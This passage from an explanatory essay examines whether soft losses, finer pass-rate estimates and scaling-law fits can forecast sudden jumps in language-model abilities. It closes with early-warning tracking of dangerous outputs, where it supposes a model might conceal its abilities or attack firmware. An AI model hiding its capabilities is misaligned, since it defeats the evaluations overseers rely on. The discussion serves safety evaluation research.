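The proposal suggests grouping examples whose losses have similar gradients, on the assumption that they use the same parts of the network. Michaud and colleagues used a similar method to look for skills. Sorting examples by hand would require developers to foresee every ability they care about. A more elaborate version would let an example belong partly to several groups, which would avoid choosing a fixed number of them.

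A commenter objected that abilities depend on one another in ways that groups may not capture. A model might learn to add numbers written as words by combining its knowledge of arithmetic and number words, even if nobody had made a group for that task. The proposer expected such a combined ability to rise only slightly more sharply than its two components. That is reasonable if success requires two steps and their probabilities multiply, but performance on a task with many steps could still rise abruptly.

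The commenter also warned that changing how training weights its data could alter what kind of model results. In earlier experiments, whether a network learned to pick up new tasks from examples in its prompt depended on how unevenly classes were represented in the data. More even training might produce a model without this ability, which a little further training could later restore. A developer might then release a model that seemed safe only because a useful ability was temporarily missing. The proposer agreed that this would be a serious problem and added that developers would be unlikely to adopt the method if it made their models much worse.

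The proposal came with no experiments. Its central assumption is that a model improves gradually once training gives an ability enough weight, but the parity puzzles give reason to doubt this. While the model is guessing between two answers, its loss stays at about 0.69. Squaring the loss multiplies the gradient by twice the loss, or about 1.39, and this factor stays the same however long the plateau lasts. By contrast, the weight that ln p gives a problem keeps increasing as the pass rate approaches zero. If progress is slow because the useful gradient is very faint, multiplying it by 1.39 will shorten the plateau only modestly.

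Grouping could even make the overall loss fall more abruptly. A smooth average depends on networks learning skills at different times, and averaging within each group removes much of the difference between common and rare skills. In Nam and colleagues' two-layer model, skills with equal weight and equal starting strength rise together, but each still plateaus before rising rapidly. A fair test of grouped loss would therefore have to record the loss on each ability as well as the average, and compare both with an ordinary run from the same starting weights.

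## Whether a soft loss can forecast the hard score

A soft loss that improves steadily is most useful if researchers can use it to predict when a hard score will rise. Wei wrote that this would require using the accuracy and cross-entropy of small models to predict a large model's cross-entropy, then converting that prediction into exact-match accuracy. His own data did not allow this. He also stressed that predictability varies widely. Researchers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, but they couldn't predict other behaviours even from models trained with half the computation.

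A forecast of accuracy from a soft loss can fail if the loss departs from its trend or if models with the same loss have very different accuracies.

### What a given loss guarantees

Suppose a model writes its answer by taking the most probable token each time. If the answer is wrong, there is a first wrong token, and everything before it matches the correct answer. As with any wrong top choice, the cross-entropy at that position is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The other tokens cannot have negative losses. A wrong answer therefore always has a total loss of at least 0.69, and averaging over a test gives:

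mean answer loss ≥ error rate × ln 2

error rate ≤ mean answer loss / ln 2

If the model samples its answers instead, its accuracy is at least exp(−mean answer loss). The table compares the two guarantees.

| Mean answer loss | Lowest possible accuracy with top choices | Lowest possible accuracy with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0% | 14% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 37% |
| 0.69 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.35 | 50% | 70% |
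| 0.07 | 90% | 93% |

For top choices, the guarantee comes too late to give warning. On the curve fitted to GPT-3's addition scores, the answer loss falls below 0.69 at about 52 billion parameters, a size at which the model would already answer half of the problems correctly.

A high mean loss doesn't imply low accuracy either, because a few problems with very high losses can account for most of it. To convert a loss into an accuracy, researchers have to measure how the two are related in existing models and assume that the relationship holds for larger ones.

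The calculation also assumes one correct answer. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, point out that many tasks have several valid solutions, and even the string "123" can come from three different token sequences in GPT-4's vocabulary. Suppose 1,000 different programs solve a problem and a model gives each a probability of 0.0009. The model solves the problem 90% of the time, yet its loss on any one reference program is 7.0. A loss below 0.69 on the reference would still guarantee success, because the model would then write the reference. But programmers can choose names and layouts freely, so the loss on any one program may never get that low.

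### Why loss can improve while accuracy does not

On multiple-choice tests, a model can lower its loss by raising the probability of every option, right or wrong. When Wei and colleagues tested LaMDA, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options rose together until training used a little over 10^22 operations, then separated. Extending the trend for the right options would not have shown at what scale the two would separate.

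The table shows how this can happen on one question with four options. The figures are invented.

| Model | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Other two options together | All other text | Loss on correct option | Correct option's share of the four | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 3.91 | 25% | Wrong |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 25% | Wrong |
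| Large | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 1.08 | 38% | Right |

The loss falls by 2.3 between the small and medium models because the medium model has learned to reply with one of the options, though it is no better at choosing among them. The next fall is only 0.5, but the model's answer changes.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely the scores of five families of language models followed their training computation on each question in twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. When the score was the log-probability of the correct option, the correlation exceeded 0.75 on about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a science test. When the score was the correct option's share of the total probability given to the available options, the correlation exceeded 0.75 on only 40% of them.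 Using the Brier score instead of that share made little difference, and accuracy followed computation even less closely.

Much of the predictability therefore disappeared before any all-or-nothing scoring took place, which limits how well the Brier score can forecast. It smoothed the jumps when researchers rescored existing LaMDA models, but that doesn't necessarily help anyone predict how the next model will perform.

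The probability of the correct option is not enough to forecast accuracy, even when averaged over many questions. Suppose the correct option has a probability of 0.4. The model chooses correctly if the other three have 0.2 each, but not if one of them has 0.6. A forecaster would therefore also need to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as computation increases, which might make this possible. But among questions with the same probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

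Even the 90% figure does not measure forecasting accuracy, because two of the study's three correlation measures compare only rankings. A score that improves very slightly with each of ten models and then jumps at the eleventh would correlate perfectly with computation on those two measures.

### Estimating very small pass rates

Hu and colleagues kept the hard score but measured it more finely. A test that takes one answer per problem can rarely distinguish a pass rate of one in 10,000 from zero. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a problem until r of them pass, where r is 1 or 2, and stops after a large number of attempts, such as 100,000, if too few pass. If it takes K attempts to get r passes, the estimated pass rate is r/K.

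To extrapolate these estimates, they assumed that the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

pass rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

ln(−ln(pass rate)) = ln c − α × ln N

Here c and α are positive constants for each task. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this formula for exact match in 2023, with the length of the answer included in c. The second version is a straight line in ln N, so researchers can fit it to small models and extend it to larger ones.

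Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code and general text. In each series, they used the smaller models to predict the largest model's pass rate in two ways. The first method extended a line fitted to the average pass rate. The second predicted the pass rate on each problem separately and then averaged the predictions. When a problem had too few successes, the second method estimated its pass rate from the loss on a reference answer.

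They tested the forecasts on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and on two BIG-bench tasks, working out dates and naming a film from a string of emoji. A jump in performance has been reported on the emoji task. The errors in the table are relative to the actual pass rate.

| Task | Actual pass rate | Forecast from the average | Error | Forecast from individual problems | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
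| HumanEval, first series | 5.990% | 6.550% | +9% | 5.987% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.279% | 5.191% | +21% | 4.402% | +3% |
| Dates, second series | 0.346% | 0.377% | +9% | 0.352% | +2% |
| Films, second series | 0.261% | 0.238% | −9% | 0.311% | +19% |

These results partly answer Wei, because they include a forecast on a task with a reported jump, and a soft loss helped with the hardest problems. But the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest, and it still failed at least 94% of the time on every task. The forecasts therefore covered only the beginning of the rise, before it became steep. Hu and colleagues emphasise the 0.05% error, the smallest of the four.

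Stopping after one or two successes also makes the estimates too high on average. If the true pass rate is one in 10,000, 1/K averages about nine times that rate, and the estimate with r = 2 averages about twice it. The "actual" pass rates come from the same procedure, so a forecast could match them without matching the true pass rate. The method is also unsuitable for multiple-choice tests, where guessing produces far more successes than a small improvement in ability does.

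The straight line did not fit every task. Hu and colleagues tested models on eight tasks that required picking up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five, improvement accelerated as the models grew. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so the curves were incomplete. The researchers could fit the accelerating curves afterwards but did not forecast them.

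Requiring several correct steps would not explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if success on each step follows the formula above, success on the whole task slows down relative to a straight line, because the fastest-improving steps raise it at first and the slowest step limits it later. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that the most successful one determines the result.

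For example, suppose the answer loss is 8/N^0.1 with mechanism A and 80/N with mechanism B, where N is model size relative to the smallest model.

| Relative size | Pass rate with A | Pass rate with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | Practically 0% |
| 10 | 0.17% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.64% | 45% |

A succeeds more often than B in the two smaller models, and extending A's curve gives a forecast pass rate of 0.64% for the largest model. The actual pass rate would be 45%, because B has overtaken A. Measuring the small models' overall pass rates more precisely would not help much, since B contributes almost nothing to them. A curve with two mechanisms fit the data better than a straight line, but it has more adjustable numbers, and Hu and colleagues describe their test of the idea as superficial.

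### Grouping questions by difficulty

Tung-Yu Wu and Melody Lo, in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tried to predict a jump in performance using only models below the scale where it occurs. They relied on the finding that performance on easy and hard questions can move in opposite directions, which keeps the average flat. One hard question in MMLU asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, smaller models gave a 29% probability to an option that would be correct without the word "doesn't", and 18% to the right answer. A somewhat better model might do worse on such a question because it has learned more about heat but still misses the negation.

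The Slice-and-Sandwich method sorts questions into three groups by how well the smaller models did on them. It fits one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group, extends both to larger models and averages them. The score for each question is −(1 − q)², where q is the correct option's share of the probability assigned to the options. The method then converts this soft score into accuracy using a straight line fitted to the smaller models, much as Wei had proposed.

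On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted a rise that a single S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy missed. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve did fairly well but missed the acceleration that Slice-and-Sandwich predicted.

However, Wu and Lo located each threshold by eye on a graph that already showed the rise, then made the forecast from the models below it. Someone without the larger models would not know that the rise was about to begin. They also chose curves to suit the shapes they expected, using a fifth-degree polynomial for easy questions and a second-degree one for hard questions. A fifth-degree polynomial can turn steeply up or down just beyond the data, so a correct forecast on three datasets is modest evidence that the method would work on a new one.

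### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often accuracy follows a simple curve when plotted against the loss on general text. They found such a curve on only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) from an earlier study. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated too much, showed no trend or rose abruptly. Jumps are thus only one of several reasons a forecast from the loss can fail.

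The text used to measure the loss also affected the results. When the researchers measured loss on a text collection called C4, models trained on another collection, RedPajama, seemed to do better on a conversational question-answering test than models trained on C4 with the same loss. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed. They also compared two studies that used several of the same training collections and tests. Accuracy on a test of common sense followed a clean curve in one study but changed direction in the other, although the studies differed in details such as the number of answer options.

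The 39% figure describes how well the usual method worked on one set of experiments, so it doesn't establish that the other tasks are unpredictable in principle. Lourie and colleagues found that in one case a trend seemed to be missing because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

A reply from Apple came later that year. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that forecasters do better to leave out the soft loss. The developers of Llama 3, for example, had used computation to predict the loss on correct answers, then used that loss to predict accuracy. Each stage adds its own error. Krajewski and colleagues instead fitted accuracy Q directly to training computation C:

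−ln Q = A / C^α

Here A and α are positive constants for each benchmark. The curve is the same type that Hu and colleagues used, with computation in place of parameters. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored zero.

They tested the formula on twelve benchmarks by predicting the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as the models used to fit it. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K. They found that direct forecasts extrapolated better than the two-stage method.

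But the fit excluded every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores are noisy. A forecaster with only the excluded runs would have nothing to fit, and Wei's challenge is about that situation. The results show that once accuracy has begun to rise, the rest of the rise can be predictable, and that past accuracy may then be a better guide than a soft loss.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens, without averaging those losses. Over 66 tasks, its mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. It also worked on model families and tasks absent from its training data.

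A forecaster can miss large jumps on a few tasks and still have an average error this small. If a forecaster completely missed a 40-point jump on three of the 66 tasks but was off by 0.2 points on the others, the mean error would be about 2 points. To test forecasts of emergence, researchers would have to report the errors separately for tasks on which accuracy was still near chance when they made the forecast.

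Predicting the loss itself from very small models is also difficult. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, used models with 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. They varied training settings such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could not see a reliable power law. They could see one with 64, but the forecasts were accurate only with 256. Good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A bend in the loss across small models could therefore result from poor tuning rather than be a sign of a coming jump.

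To compare designs, Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they reach the same loss. They add that researchers often can't predict those abilities. The loss can therefore show which of two designs is better without showing what a larger model will be able to do.

### Equal loss with different abilities

The condition about training data matters because models can have nearly the same loss but different abilities. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) showed this in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*. They continued training two versions of Llama 2, which had learned mainly from English, one on Basque text alone and the other on Basque text mixed with 20% English. The table gives each version's perplexity on unseen Basque text and its average accuracy on Basque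 multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Further training text | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.1% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | Basque and English | 2.82 | 42.5% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | Basque only | 2.79 | 35.2% |

The 13-billion-parameter model trained only on Basque predicted Basque text slightly better than the one also trained on English, but scored 7 points lower on the tests. At 7 billion parameters, the accuracy of the model trained on both languages rose by 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the Basque-only model's accuracy never rose sharply. Their perplexity curves looked very similar throughout training.

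The difference came largely from the models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Elhady and colleagues tested this with tasks that need no particular language, such as finding the largest number in a list after seeing three solved examples. In the 7-billion-parameter model trained only on Basque, accuracy on these tasks fell almost to zero within the first few training steps and then recovered only partly. Including English for just the first 10% of training worked about as well as including it throughout.

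This is strong evidence against relying on general-text loss when the training data changes. It doesn't conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that models with the same pretraining loss perform alike, because their models all trained on the same mixture of text.

The experiment also supports a different use of soft losses, which is to measure them on the test itself to detect problems well before they affect accuracy. Elhady and colleagues measured perplexity on the answers to the multiple-choice tests, and it spiked in the Basque-only model during the first few steps. The gap between right and wrong answers was also much smaller in that model than in the other. The difference in accuracy between the two models became prominent only around step 3,000. The loss on Basque text did not reveal the problem.

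### Tracking the probability of dangerous behaviour

One informal proposal is to use soft losses as an early warning of dangerous behaviour. Developers would track the log-probability that successive models assign to a harmful output. If the probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million, an ordinary test would almost certainly still find nothing, but the developers could see the trend.

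As on multiple-choice tests, the trend could be misleading. Larger models write more coherent text of every kind, so the probability of a coherent harmful reply may rise even if the model is no more inclined to produce harm. Developers would need to compare it with a similar harmless reply:

ln P(harmful reply) − ln P(similar harmless reply)

If the first term rises from −30 to −20 and the second from −28 to −18, the difference stays at −2. Trends can also reverse, as the log-probability of wrong options did in LaMDA, so a steady trend in small models may not continue in larger ones.

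A more basic objection is that many dangerous behaviours have no fixed text to score. Cross-entropy works for 15 plus 23 because the target, 38, is known in advance. A model could conceal its abilities or attack a computer's firmware through countless sequences of words and actions, many of which would depend on how people or other systems responded. As in the example of the 1,000 programs, each sequence could be very improbable even if the behaviour as a whole was common.

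CSET cites a RAND Corporation study in which groups of researchers spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks, some with access to a language model and some without. The models of the time did not seem to help. CSET thinks it would be hard to devise a continuous measure that predicts when a future model would make a significant difference. Even for arithmetic, where the target is obvious, researchers introduced the soft scores only after they had seen the jumps.

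Developers who sample many attempts, as Hu and colleagues did, do not need a fixed text, as long as they can recognise a success. But to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, they would need about 30,000 attempts. That is feasible for short programming problems. For a task that takes an hour, it would require more than three years of running time, and every attempt would have to run where a success could do no harm.
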